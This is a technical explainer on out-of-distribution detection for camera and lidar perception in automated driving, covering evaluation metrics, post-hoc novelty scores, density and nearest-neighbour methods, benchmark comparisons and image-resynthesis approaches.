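# Out-of-distribution detection for camera and lidar perception networks

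## Inputs a perception network was not trained for

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means recognising inputs that come from a different distribution than a machine-learning model's training data. In automated driving, the model is a perception network, which turns camera images or lidar scans into a labelled description of the road. The main concern is usually an object of a class absent from the training data, such as a mattress or a kangaroo. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) dates the term to 2017 and uses driving as a leading example, saying that a vehicle should issue a warning and hand control to the driver when it meets something it was not trained to handle.

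### What the networks output

A semantic segmentation network assigns each pixel of a camera image one class from a short, fixed list. Cityscapes, a widely used dataset of urban street images, has 19 classes, including road, car and person. For each pixel, the network computes one raw number per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one, and the class with the highest probability becomes the pixel's label.

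An object detector typically produces about a thousand candidate bounding boxes with class scores and discards every box below a confidence cut-off (Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues, 2025, *FindMeIfYouCan*). Many detectors then remove overlapping duplicates. Engineers usually pick the cut-off that gives the best accuracy on the known classes, so unknown objects do not affect the choice.

Lidar measures distance with laser pulses and returns a point cloud, a set of positions in three dimensions. Lidar segmentation assigns each point a class, and lidar detection places three-dimensional boxes around groups of points. Points are sparse and vary in density, unlike pixels, which fill a regular grid. Li, Kang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* that this makes it harder to separate familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones.

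### Why an unknown object gets a known label

All of these networks are normally closed-set, meaning they can only give answers that are on the training list. *Neural Distribution Prior for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Li, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) shows a closed-set lidar segmentation model labeling an armchair on the road as "road". Software that plans a path from those labels would treat the armchair as drivable surface.

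Softmax divides all of the probability among the classes a network was trained on, even when the input belongs to none of them. Suppose a network has three classes and gives a point on an armchair the logits 4 for road, 1 for car and 0 for person. Softmax raises *e* to each logit and divides by the total, which yields 93.6%, 4.7% and 1.7%. The 93.6% shows only that road fits better than the other two classes, and all three may fit badly.

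An object detector is trained to box known classes and suppress everything else, so it either gives an unknown object a known class with a score above the cut-off or produces no box for it. *VOS* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2022) shows an example of the first failure, in which a detector whose classes included no animals made a confident prediction for a moose. The second failure is also common. When Montoya and colleagues ran a detector trained on driving images over an existing test set of unknown objects, it produced no box above the cut-off for 59% of the images in one part of the set. A novelty score computed for each box cannot flag objects that have no box.

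Adding classes to the list still leaves some objects out. *Language-Guided Open-World Anomaly Segmentation* (2025) points out that even open-vocabulary networks, which match image regions to class names written as text, need a fixed vocabulary when they run, so someone still has to think of including "armchair" beforehand.

### What counts as out-of-distribution

An in-distribution input comes from the same distribution as the training data. For a network trained on daytime city driving, a parked car at noon is in-distribution. An input from a different distribution is out-of-distribution (OOD). Yang and colleagues distinguish two ways the distribution can change.

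Semantic shift introduces new classes. Li, Kang and colleagues give the example of a kangaroo, which city driving datasets lack. Covariate shift changes how the input looks while the labels stay valid. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a vision model that was trained on daytime images and then has to work at night. *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* (Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann, 2025) adds that semantic novelty usually affects only part of an otherwise ordinary image, whereas fog or rain alters the whole image. Some cases don't fit neatly into either category, such as a car with a large bullbar or a trailer, where the class is known but the shape is new.

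The training distribution also differs from the operational design domain, the set of conditions in which a vehicle is meant to drive. Hodge and colleagues illustrate the difference with traffic signs. For a vehicle developed for Europe, a Chinese sign is outside the domain. A rare European sign is inside it, but the training set may have too few pictures of that sign for the network to learn it.

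OOD inputs also differ in how closely they resemble the training classes. Near-distribution inputs resemble them closely, as a golf cart resembles a car, while far-distribution inputs, such as an armchair, do not. *Towards Open World Detection* (2025) summarises the "far" category in the OpenOOD benchmark as datasets that differ substantially in content or in domain. A good far-distribution result on that benchmark may be partly due to a change in image style, and it is little evidence that a detector will flag a golf cart.

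Much novelty is benign, meaning that the network handles the new input correctly or that the input poses no hazard. An example is a street at dusk where every car still gets the right label. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) brightened a standard set of test photographs in steps, and a classifier's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%, 55.2% and finally 37.9%. Nothing in that sequence marks the step at which the photographs become OOD, and after the first step the classifier was still right about four times in five. Networks also make mistakes on ordinary inputs, which an OOD detector will let through. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), a study of vision-based aircraft landing, therefore treats OOD detection as at best a rough proxy for catching errors.

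A network cannot be right about an object of a new class, as Guérin and colleagues note, so such an object is benign only if it is harmless where it stands. Benchmark designers have to set a rule for deciding which objects are harmless. *DriveOSS* (Yan, Bhanderi and colleagues, 2026), a lidar and camera benchmark, counts an unlisted object as an outlier only if it is on or immediately beside the drivable surface. It excludes benches, bus shelters and bins on the far side of the sidewalk from scoring, so a detector is not penalized for flagging them. Li, Xiang and colleagues, by contrast, present high scores on roadside rubbish bins as correct detections.

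### One task under several names

Anomaly detection and open-set recognition overlap heavily with OOD detection. In Yang and colleagues' scheme, anomaly detection treats all normal data as one group, without sorting it into classes, and looks for departures caused by either kind of shift. Open-set recognition must classify inputs from known classes and reject inputs from unknown ones. Yang and colleagues regard this as practically the same problem as OOD detection for classification, though researchers approach the two differently. Open-set researchers usually hold back some classes of one dataset as unknowns and discourage extra training data, while OOD researchers bring in other datasets and often train on examples that stand in for unknowns.

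Other papers define "anomaly" and "OOD" differently. *Out-of-Distribution Segmentation in Autonomous Driving* (Shoeb, Nowzad and Gottschalk, 2025) uses "anomaly" for rare instances within the known distribution, such as an atypical vehicle, and "OOD" for unknown classes, but acknowledges that no definition is universally accepted. Li, Kang and colleagues tie OOD detection to semantic shift and anomaly detection to covariate shift. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (Wang, Vaze and Han, 2024) ties OOD detection to covariate shift and open-set recognition to semantic shift, so its use of "OOD detection" is nearly the opposite of Li, Kang and colleagues'. Yan and colleagues use "anomaly segmentation" for scoring each lidar point and "open-set segmentation" for giving each point either a known class or the label "outlier". A paper's list of test objects is therefore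 a better guide to what it tested than its title.

### Scores, thresholds and three measures

An OOD detector gives each item a score *s*, where higher means more likely OOD, and raises an alarm when *s* exceeds a threshold. An item may be an image, a pixel, a box or a lidar point. Schmidt and colleagues, among others, reverse the scale. Here are ten invented image regions from a network trained to recognize cars, buses, pedestrians, signs and buildings.

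| Region | Status | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Armchair | OOD | 0.95 |
| Half-hidden car | In-distribution | 0.90 |
| Mattress | OOD | 0.80 |
| Distant pedestrian | In-distribution | 0.70 |
| Bus in shade | In-distribution | 0.60 |
| Golf cart | OOD | 0.50 |
| Traffic sign | In-distribution | 0.40 |
| Pedestrian | In-distribution | 0.30 |
| Car | In-distribution | 0.20 |
| Building | In-distribution | 0.10 |

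A threshold of 0.75 catches the armchair and the mattress, misses the golf cart and raises one false alarm, on the half-hidden car. Because the result depends on the threshold, researchers use measures that summarise the whole ranking or fix one operating point.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random OOD item scores higher than a random in-distribution item. *Out-of-Distribution Detection on Graphs* (2025) writes it with half credit for ties:

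AUROC = P(*s*_OOD > *s*_ID) + ½ P(*s*_OOD = *s*_ID)

Pairing each of the three OOD items with each of the seven in-distribution items gives 21 pairs. The detector ranks the armchair as more anomalous than all seven in-distribution items, the mattress as more anomalous than six, and the golf cart as more anomalous than four. It therefore orders 17 of the 21 pairs correctly, which gives an AUROC of 81%, compared with 50% for chance.

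Average precision (AP) is the area under the precision-recall curve for the OOD class. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, and recall is the share of OOD items caught. AP sums the precision at each step down the list, weighted by the gain in recall: AP = Σ (R_j − R_{j−1}) P_j. Precision is 1/1 at the armchair, 2/3 at the mattress and 3/6 at the golf cart, and each item adds a third to recall, so AP is 72%.

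FPR95 is the share of in-distribution items flagged when the threshold is set to catch 95% of OOD items. With only three OOD items, that means catching all of them, so the threshold has to drop just below 0.50. At that threshold, the detector also flags three of the seven in-distribution items, giving an FPR95 of 43%.

Unlike AUROC and FPR95, AP depends on how rare the unknowns are. Replacing each in-distribution region in the toy list with a hundred copies of itself lowers AP from 72% to 34% but leaves AUROC at 81% and FPR95 at 43%. Unknowns are far rarer in real scans than in the toy list. The DriveOSS test set averages about 308 OOD points per lidar scan, and the model with the best AUROC on it (91.70%) has an AP of only 4.44%.

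The measures can also rank detectors differently. In the same test, the detector with the highest AP, 12.57%, has an FPR95 of 100%. AP rises when a detector places some unknown points at the very top of the ranking. FPR95 depends on the unknown points that are hardest to catch, and this detector can catch those only by flagging essentially everything. Even the model with the best AUROC has an FPR95 of 32.66%, which means false alarms on about a third of the ordinary points.

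A reader comparing papers has to check which class counts as positive. *VOS*, by Du and colleagues, which concerns object detectors, treats in-distribution items as the positive class, and *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) states the same convention. The threshold then accepts 95% of in-distribution items, and FPR95 is the share of OOD items accepted as known. On the toy list, accepting all seven known regions puts the threshold at 0.90, and the mattress and the golf cart pass as known. FPR95 is now 67% instead of 43%, from the same ten scores. AP also changes, from 72% to 92%, if it is computed for the in-distribution class, while AUROC stays the same. For driving, FPR95 with OOD items as the positive class measures how many false alarms come with catching nearly every unknown, whereas the in-distribution version measures how many unknowns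 are missed by a detector that seldom raises a false alarm.

### What a builder has to decide

An OOD detector can score a whole image, each pixel or lidar point, or each detected box. A single score per image can register fog but cannot locate an unfamiliar object such as an armchair. Du and colleagues criticize image-level scoring because an image may be OOD in only one region. Scores per pixel or point locate the object, but large objects dominate the results, so some benchmarks add component-level metrics that count whole objects. A score per box is easy to add to an existing detector, but objects that the detector fails to box get no score.

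Designers must also decide which kinds of novelty a detector should report. Drivers expect a perception network to cope with dusk and drizzle, and an alarm at every change of light would make the vehicle useless. Yang and colleagues argue that a detector should flag inputs to which the model cannot, or should not, generalise, which for most vision tasks means new classes. Guérin and colleagues propose judging a monitor by whether it catches the network's errors, rather than by whether it detects out-of-distribution inputs. Their criterion is closer to what safety requires, but the inputs that should be flagged then depend on the particular network and change when engineers retrain it.

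The last decision is what the system should do after an alarm. The simplest response is to replace the network's label with "unknown", but false alarms then overwrite correct labels. When Yan and colleagues did this with a threshold set to catch 95% of OOD points in validation data, the best model's mean overlap with the true regions of the known classes fell from 40.99% to 22.98%. The system can hand control to a driver only if there is one. Braking or steering around the object requires some idea of what it is. *VOLA* (2026) gives the example of a deer and a fallen mattress, which would both be labelled "unknown" although one is a vulnerable animal and the other an obstacle. Hodge and colleagues recommend deciding, as part of deployment, the immediate action for each alert, how to assess its impact and how to correct its cause.

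## Scoring novelty with a network that is already trained

Post-hoc methods compute an OOD score from the features, logits or softmax probabilities that a trained perception network already produces for each pixel, lidar point or box, so they require no further training. *OpenOOD* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) compared 35 methods for OOD detection and related tasks and found that post-hoc scores were generally no worse than methods that change the training.

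Most of those tests gave each image a single score, and their rankings of methods carry over only partly to road scenes. *Efficacy of Pixel-Level OOD Detection for Semantic Segmentation* (2019) adapted image-level methods to score individual pixels, and found that the methods that did best on whole images did not necessarily do best on pixels.

### Softmax confidence and entropy

The simplest score uses the network's confidence in its own label. With *f*_k for the logit of class *k* and *p*_k for its softmax probability, the score is

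*s* = 1 − max_k *p*_k

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) proposed this maximum softmax probability score in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, after observing that classifiers tend to be less confident on unfamiliar inputs than on inputs they classify correctly. The armchair that a network labels "road" with 93.6% confidence scores 0.064, which is enough for an alarm if ordinary road pixels score 0.001.

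A detector can work even when the network is badly overconfident, because it only has to rank familiar inputs above novel ones. Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, and its average confidence was 91%. Its confidence on real digits was usually even higher, so confidence separated digits from noise with an AUROC of 90%.

Entropy uses all of the probabilities instead of the largest one:

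*H* = −Σ_k *p*_k log *p*_k

The entropy of the predicted probabilities is zero when one class has all the probability and reaches log *K* when *K* classes share it equally. The probabilities (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) have the same maximum, but their entropies are 0.69 and 1.04. In practice, entropy and the maximum probability often behave alike as scores. Hendrycks and Gimpel tried the divergence of the probabilities from a uniform distribution, which is equivalent to entropy, and its results correlated highly with those of the maximum probability.

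Both scores rise whenever the network can't clearly distinguish between known classes, whether or not the object is new. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*, point out that a network with many similar classes spreads probability among them, so a familiar object can get low confidence. In street scenes, they found high scores along the outlines of ordinary objects, where two classes meet.

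### Maximum logit and energy

Hendrycks and colleagues proposed skipping the softmax and using the largest logit, with its sign reversed so that higher still means more likely OOD:

*s* = −max_k *f*_k

Energy combines all of the logits. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, define it, in its simplest form, as

*E* = −log Σ_k exp(*f*_k)

Here are the four scores for three invented pixels.

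| Logits | Top softmax probability | Entropy | Maximum-logit score | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 2, 1) | 0.9995 | 0.004 | −10 | −10.0 |
| (4, −4, −5) | 0.9995 | 0.004 | −4 | −4.0 |
| (10, 10, 1) | 0.5000 | 0.69 | −10 | −10.7 |

Each logit in the second row is 6 lower than in the first. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so it discards this shift and gives both pixels the same probabilities, and therefore the same entropy. Their energies differ by 6. If familiar objects usually produce large logits, the second pixel's lower logits suggest that it shows something unfamiliar.

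The third row could be a familiar vehicle that the network cannot clearly classify as a bus or a truck. It looks novel when scored by softmax or entropy, but its largest logit is as high as in the first row. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that something similar happens at object boundaries, where the largest logit can stay steady as one class changes to the next. They still saw many false alarms there when scoring by the largest logit, though fewer than with softmax.

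Energy and the maximum-logit score are always close. With *K* classes, energy is lower by at most log *K*, which is 2.9 for the 19 Cityscapes classes. Liu and colleagues also derive how both relate to softmax confidence:

log max_k *p*_k = *E* + max_k *f*_k

The logarithm of softmax confidence is the sum of the energy and the maximum logit. A familiar input tends to have low energy, which lowers the sum, and a high maximum logit, which raises it. These opposing effects make softmax confidence a weaker novelty score.

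In an example from Liu and colleagues, a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, was 100% confident on a CIFAR-10 test image and 99% confident on a picture of a house number. The energies were −11.19 and −7.11, respectively. Across six OOD datasets, switching from softmax to energy lowered average FPR95, with known images as the positive class, from 51.04% to 33.01%. Average AUROC rose only from 90.90% to 91.88%, and softmax had the higher AUROC on two of the six.

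Familiar inputs tend to have low energy because each training step raises the logit of the correct class and lowers the others, so the correct class soon dominates the sum inside the logarithm. Liu and colleagues go further and describe energy as aligned with the probability density of the inputs. That link is loose, because adding the same constant to every logit of an input changes its energy but not the usual training loss. The loss also doesn't require unfamiliar objects to have high energy.

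The advantage of the maximum logit over softmax grows with the number of similar classes. Hendrycks and colleagues measured a difference in AUROC of 0.14 points on CIFAR-10 and almost 10 points on a dataset with 365 kinds of scene. On StreetHazards, a simulated driving dataset with 250 kinds of inserted object, the maximum logit raised AP from 6.6% to 10.6% and cut FPR95 from 33.7% to 26.5%. On BDD-Anomaly, which uses real driving images with motorcycles, bicycles and trains held out of training, it cut FPR95 from 24.5% to 14.0%. Scoring by the probability of the catch-all "background" class worked much worse, with an AUROC of 58.6% on StreetHazards.

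*From Pixel to Mask* (Zhao, Li and Guo, 2025) describes two refinements. Standardized maximum logits correct for the fact that some classes tend to produce larger logits than others. Suppose the top logit averages 12 for pixels classified as road, with a standard deviation of 1, and 6 for pixels classified as pole, with a standard deviation of 2. A road pixel with a top logit of 8 is then four standard deviations below average, while a pole pixel with a top logit of 5 is only half a standard deviation below, although the raw maximum logit ranks the pole pixel as more novel. ODIN keeps the softmax but first divides the logits by a constant, the temperature, and shifts the input pixels slightly in the direction that raises the top probability. The shift tends to raise that probability more for known inputs than for novel ones. Hendrycks and colleagues left ODIN out of their main comparisons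 because it assumes that engineers can tune it for each source of OOD examples.

### Dropout and ensembles

Another approach is to measure how much several predictions for the same image disagree. An ensemble gets these predictions from separately trained networks, while Monte Carlo dropout needs only one network. Dropout randomly switches off parts of a network during training, and Monte Carlo dropout keeps doing this after training, so repeated passes over one image give different outputs.

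Let *p*^t be the probabilities from pass *t*, and *p̄* their average over *T* passes. The entropy of the average, called predictive entropy, splits into two parts:

*H*(*p̄*) = [*H*(*p̄*) − (1/*T*) Σ_t *H*(*p*^t)] + (1/*T*) Σ_t *H*(*p*^t)

The bracketed part is the mutual information between the prediction and the network's weights. It measures epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge and can shrink with more training data. The other part measures aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from ambiguous data. A distant smudge that could be a pedestrian or a pole stays ambiguous no matter how many pedestrians the training set contains. *The Fishyscapes Benchmark* (Blum, Sarlin and colleagues, 2019) applied both predictive entropy and mutual information to the pixels of street scenes.

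An example with two classes and two forward passes shows how predictive entropy and mutual information differ. If both passes give (0.5, 0.5) for an ambiguous pixel, predictive entropy is 0.69 and mutual information is zero, because the outputs are identical. If one pass gives (0.99, 0.01) and the other (0.01, 0.99), the average is still (0.5, 0.5), so predictive entropy is still 0.69, but mutual information is 0.64. Shoeb and colleagues therefore call predictive entropy unreliable for OOD detection when the data include ambiguous inputs.

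Mutual information avoids that confusion, but it rises only when the predictions disagree. If every pass labels the armchair "road" with 93.6% confidence, mutual information is zero. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) show in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that disagreement also fades as the training set grows, even though unknown objects remain just as possible.

Results for dropout on driving images are inconsistent. Hendrycks and colleagues used the variance of the probabilities across passes as the score. This score had a higher AUROC than softmax on BDD-Anomaly (90.8% against 87.7%) but a lower one on StreetHazards (69.9% against 87.7%).

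### Distance from the training features

A segmentation network may compute hundreds of features for each location and reduce them to 19 logits. This step can discard information that does not help separate the known classes, so some detectors score the features instead of the logits.

Mahalanobis distance measures how far a feature vector *z* lies from each class, taking into account how much the class varies in each direction. The builder runs the training set through the network once and computes the mean *μ*_c of the features for each class and a covariance matrix Σ, which records how the features vary together. The score is the squared distance to the nearest class:

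*s* = min_c (*z* − *μ*_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*z* − *μ*_c)

Suppose a class has its mean at (0, 0) and two uncorrelated features with variances 4 and 1. The points (2, 0) and (0, 2) have the same Euclidean distance from the mean, but their squared Mahalanobis distances are 2²/4 = 1 and 2²/1 = 4. The second point is more unusual because the class rarely varies that much along the second feature.

Dividing by the variance turns tiny estimation errors into huge distances in directions where the features hardly vary. Hendrycks and colleagues tried the method with 1,000 image classes and repeatedly got numerical failures instead of scores. The method also assumes that each class forms one bell-shaped cloud of features, which is doubtful for street pixels because parts of the same object, such as a car's wheels and windscreen, can look very different.

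Nearest-neighbour scores do not rely on that assumption. They use the distance from a feature vector to its *k*-th closest vector in the training set, as *Revisiting Energy-Based Model for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) describes. With *k* = 1, a single mislabelled or unusual training pixel is enough to make a similar unknown look familiar. A larger *k* requires several close neighbours. Nearest-neighbour scoring also requires the system to store training features and search them for every new location.

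Other methods combine features with logits. ReAct caps unusually large features at a fixed value before computing the logits, which reduces overconfidence. Zhao and colleagues warn that this can lower accuracy on known classes. ViM measures the part of a feature vector that lies outside the main directions of the training features and turns it into an extra logit for a made-up "unknown" class. Li, Lu and colleagues found that such combinations did not consistently beat Mahalanobis distance or softmax alone.

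### Density models

A normalizing flow can learn a more flexible shape than a bell curve. It is a neural network that transforms feature vectors, reversibly, into vectors that follow a standard normal distribution. If *g* is the transformation, the density of a feature vector is

log *p*(*z*) = log *N*(*g*(*z*)) + log |det ∂*g*/∂*z*|

where *N* is the standard normal density and the last term corrects for stretching and squeezing. In one dimension, if *g* halves every number, the value 2 becomes 1. The normal density at 1 is 0.242, and the correction halves it to 0.121. The OOD score is −log *p*(*z*), so rare features score high.

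Blum and colleagues introduced this approach to road scenes under the name Embedding Density, fitting a flow to the intermediate features of DeepLabv3+, a segmentation network. FlowEneDet, which Shoeb and colleagues describe as an extension, adds a flow network to an existing segmentation network. Its training uses the segmentation network's correctly classified pixels as positive examples and its misclassified pixels as negative ones.

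Density models sometimes give images from another dataset a higher likelihood than their own training images, so density alone is an unreliable measure of novelty. One reason is that the densest point of a distribution need not be typical of it. For example, if images have 1,000 pixels whose values each independently follow a standard normal distribution, the log density is a constant minus half the sum of the squared pixel values. That sum is close to 1,000 for nearly every training image and zero for a uniform grey image whose pixel values are all zero. The grey image therefore has a log density about 500 higher, but the model would almost never generate anything like it, because the region around it is so small that it holds almost no probability. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024) describe one remedy, which accepts an image as in-distribution only if its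 density is high and the region around it holds a non-negligible share of the probability.

The same arithmetic applies to Mahalanobis distance. In a space of 1,024 features, a vector exactly at a class mean gets the lowest possible novelty score, although hardly any training vector lies near the mean.

A density model also estimates only the known distribution, but whether an input is OOD depends on how probable it is under the unknown distribution relative to the known one. Li, Lu and colleagues give an example in which known data follow a normal distribution centred on 0 and unknown data follow one centred on 2, both with variance 1. A perfect model of the known data ranks points by their distance from 0 and reaches an AUROC of 85.5%, while a badly wrong model centred far to the left ranks them by how far right they lie and reaches 92.1%.

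They found the same conflict in real features. They fitted a mixture of normal distributions to image features, which is the model behind Mahalanobis distance, then replaced its covariance step by step with one that has equal variance in every direction. As they did so, the fit to the known data got worse and OOD detection got steadily better.

### PixOOD

*PixOOD* (Vojíř, Šochman and Matas, 2025) combines a logit with a nearest-neighbour distance and explicitly compares known and unknown densities. It uses DINOv2, a general-purpose image encoder trained without labels, and keeps the encoder's weights fixed. DINOv2 turns each 14-by-14-pixel patch into a vector of 1,024 numbers.

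Vojíř and colleagues next summarise each class with up to 1,000 reference vectors, chosen by their condensation algorithm, a relative of k-means clustering. For 19 classes these take about 78 megabytes. Storing every vector would take roughly 84 gigabytes, because they use about 2,500 Cityscapes training images, each of which yields about 8,000 patches at their image size. With several reference vectors per class, separate ones can cover different parts of a vehicle, such as wheels and windscreens. Replacing them with a single mean per class lowered AP from 94.80% to 88.14%, averaged over three sets of road images.

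A small classifier trained on the same features outputs a logit for each class. Each patch then has two numbers per class, the logit and the distance to the nearest reference vector. PixOOD fits a normal distribution to these pairs for the known data and assumes a very broad one for unknowns. The score is the ratio of the two densities. To make the score easy to interpret, PixOOD rescales it so that a threshold of 0.95 would wrongly reject 5% of the in-distribution training data.

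Combining the classifier's softmax confidence with the distance works better than using either alone. With the same features and the same three sets of images, the full method reached an AP of 94.80%, compared with 81.10% for distance alone and 73.93% for confidence alone.

PixOOD's best results on road obstacles come from a version that treats only road and sidewalk as known. It detects anything on the road that does not look like road or sidewalk, which could include an ordinary car. A second version uses one model for all 19 classes and can score the whole scene. On the anomaly track of the SegmentMeIfYouCan benchmark, where unknown objects may appear anywhere in the image, that version reached an AP of 86.00%, compared with 88.90% for cDNP, a nearest-neighbour method.

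PixOOD flags whatever is missing from its training images, including mountains, forests and a convertible with an open roof. Vojíř and colleagues consider some of these alarms useful, but flagging mountains would not be useful if it made the car stop each time.

### Results on road obstacles

Shoeb and colleagues compare many of these methods on the SegmentMeIfYouCan obstacle track, which includes night and snow scenes, and on LostAndFound-NoKnown, whose images resemble Cityscapes. Scoring on both covers only the road area. The last two rows show their own tests of a single segmentation network built on DINOv2. All values are percentages, with obstacle pixels as the positive class.

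| Method | Obstacle track AP | Obstacle track FPR95 | LostAndFound AP | LostAndFound FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 15.72 | 16.60 | 30.14 | 33.20 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 4.88 | 50.31 | 36.78 | 35.55 |
| Ensemble | 1.06 | 77.20 | 2.89 | 82.03 |
| Embedding Density | 0.82 | 46.38 | 61.70 | 10.36 |
| FlowEneDet | 73.71 | 0.97 | 79.75 | 2.92 |
| PixOOD (road and sidewalk) | 88.90 | 0.30 | 85.07 | 4.46 |
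| Entropy, DINOv2 | 42.73 | 4.27 | 36.87 | 14.86 |
| Maximum logit, DINOv2 | 42.73 | 4.26 | 60.19 | 12.88 |

The ensemble takes several times as much computation to run as a single network and does far worse than plain softmax. Shoeb and colleagues attribute the low ranking of uncertainty methods to overconfident predictions on unseen classes. The ensemble also uses predictive entropy as its score, which mixes ambiguity with lack of knowledge, so these figures do not show how well it would do with mutual information instead.

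The last two rows give the cleanest comparison between two scores because they share a network. On LostAndFound-NoKnown, the maximum logit has a much higher AP than entropy, but the FPR95 values differ by only two points, so its advantage is mostly at the top of the ranking, and obstacle pixels that are hard to detect remain so. On the obstacle track, the two scores tie on AP, although the maximum logit does better when the benchmark counts whole objects. The encoder probably matters as much as the scoring formula. Entropy on DINOv2 features has well over twice the AP of the softmax entry on the obstacle track, though the two entries differ in both network and score.

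Embedding Density falls from 61.70% to 0.82% between the two test sets. Blum and colleagues warned that changes in visual appearance can mislead feature-based methods, and the obstacle track looks much less like Cityscapes. A density model fitted to daytime streets may assign low probability to an entire snowy road, with or without an obstacle on it. FlowEneDet also uses a flow but does far better on the obstacle track, so flow-based methods do not necessarily suffer this drop.

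PixOOD's lead depends partly on treating only road and sidewalk as known classes. Vojíř and colleagues report that the version covering all 19 classes scores 82.61% on the obstacle track and 64.16% on LostAndFound-NoKnown. The LostAndFound-NoKnown score is only four points above that of the maximum logit on a DINOv2 network, a method that requires no reference vectors or density estimates. They list ODIN at 22.12% and 52.93%, above plain softmax on both sets.

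Every method in the table works without training on stand-in unknowns. Adding them to the training data, a technique called outlier exposure, raised the AP of the same DINOv2 network to 81.51% and 85.42%, but lowered its mIoU on the known classes by about two points.

### Cost at run time

Softmax, entropy, maximum logit and energy scores take almost no extra computation. A Cityscapes image has about 2.1 million pixels with 19 logits each, so energy takes some 40 million exponentials, which the softmax layer computes anyway. These scores also work on a supplier's closed perception module, provided that it exposes its logits. Zhao and colleagues count this as an advantage over Mahalanobis distance, which requires access to the training data.

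ODIN computes how each input pixel affects the top probability, alters the image accordingly, and runs the network again. Monte Carlo dropout with ten passes takes up to ten times the computation of one pass. An ensemble multiplies the computation in the same way and has to keep every network in memory.

Mahalanobis distance adds a matrix multiplication for each feature vector, and a flow adds a second network. Nearest-neighbour search takes more computation as the number of stored vectors grows, so condensing them is worthwhile.

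PixOOD is the slowest of the methods here with published timings. Vojíř and colleagues report 4.7 seconds for an image of about 2000 by 1000 pixels, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 65 metres. Much of that time goes into enlarging the feature maps sevenfold to sharpen the outlines of small objects. Removing that step cuts the time to 1.2 seconds but lowers average AP on their three road datasets from 94.80% to 92.14%. At 1200 by 720 pixels, the version without it takes 0.4 seconds, during which the car still travels more than five metres.

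## Segmenting unknown obstacles in camera images

A score computed separately for each pixel often marks only fragments of an obstacle, along with the outlines of ordinary cars and buildings. Two families of methods use larger parts of the scene. Image resynthesis generates a street image from the labels the network predicted and looks for differences between that image and the photograph. Mask-based methods divide the photograph into regions and classify each region, so the pixels of one object tend to get similar scores. Several recent systems add large general-purpose models to an existing detector.

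### Resynthesis from a label map

When a segmentation network labels an armchair "road", its label map contains no trace of the armchair. A picture generated from that map shows bare road where the photograph shows an armchair. Lis, Nakka and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting the Unexpected via Image Resynthesis*, built a detector on this difference. It works in three steps:

1. A segmentation network converts the photograph into a label map.
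2. A generator, pix2pixHD, converts the label map into a realistic street image.
3. A discrepancy network compares the generated image with the photograph and gives each pixel an OOD score.

The discrepancy network compares features of the two images at several scales, together with the labels, and learns which differences matter. Subtracting one image from the other would not work because the label map records that a car is present but not its colour, so a red car may be regenerated as blue.

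Training the discrepancy network requires no unknown objects. Lis and colleagues took the correct label maps of Cityscapes scenes, gave random objects a wrong label, such as "person" for a car, and generated images from the altered maps. The network learned to mark the objects whose labels had been changed.

Earlier detectors used autoencoders, which compress an image and then reconstruct it, on the assumption that they would reconstruct unknown objects poorly. Lis and colleagues found that autoencoders mostly return a lower-quality copy of the whole image, including the unknown objects. Reconstructing the image from a label map prevents this copying because the map has no class for an unknown object such as an armchair.

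They tested the method on LostAndFound and on Road Anomaly, their own set of 60 web photographs of animals, rocks, lost tyres and similar objects on or near roads. On both, it had a higher AUROC than dropout, an ensemble, and an autoencoder trained on road texture. It still raised false alarms, some on known things that looked unusual, such as a fence and a dark sky.

The discrepancy network can also miss an object that resembles the class the segmentation network wrongly gives it. In one failure, the segmentation network labelled animals as people and the discrepancy network detected no discrepancy. Lis and colleagues point out that the label map still contains an obstacle in such cases. A vehicle would probably brake for an animal labelled "person", so this miss is less dangerous than missing an armchair labelled "road".

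### Later resynthesis and reconstruction methods

How well resynthesis detects an unknown object depends on how the segmentation network mislabels it. *Pixel-wise Anomaly Detection in Complex Driving Scenes* (Di Biase, Blum and colleagues, 2021) shows a bird that the network labels entirely as "person", boxes that it merges into the street, and a dog that it splits into person, vegetation and terrain. The network labels the bird and the boxes with high confidence, so their softmax entropy is low and resynthesis detects them better. Entropy detects the dog better, because the network's predictions there are uncertain and the generator cannot produce a sensible image from the mixed labels.

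Their method, SynBoost, combines the two kinds of evidence. It gives the comparison network three extra maps: softmax entropy, a perceptual difference and the softmax distance. The perceptual difference adds up how far the features of the photograph and the generated image lie apart. With *p*₁ and *p*₂ as the largest and second-largest probabilities at a pixel, the softmax distance is

*D* = 1 − *p*₁ + *p*₂

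One of SynBoost's three maps scores each pixel as one minus the gap between its two highest class probabilities. An armchair pixel with 93.6% for road and 4.7% for car gets 0.11, while a pixel with 50% and 45% for its top two classes gets 0.95. SynBoost's final score is a weighted average of the three maps and the comparison network's output.

Swapping labels imitates the bird but not the dog or the boxes, so Di Biase and colleagues also trained on void regions as examples of unknown objects, using the label maps that the segmentation network predicts there. SynBoost therefore trains on stand-ins for unknown objects, although Shoeb and colleagues list it among the methods without outlier exposure.

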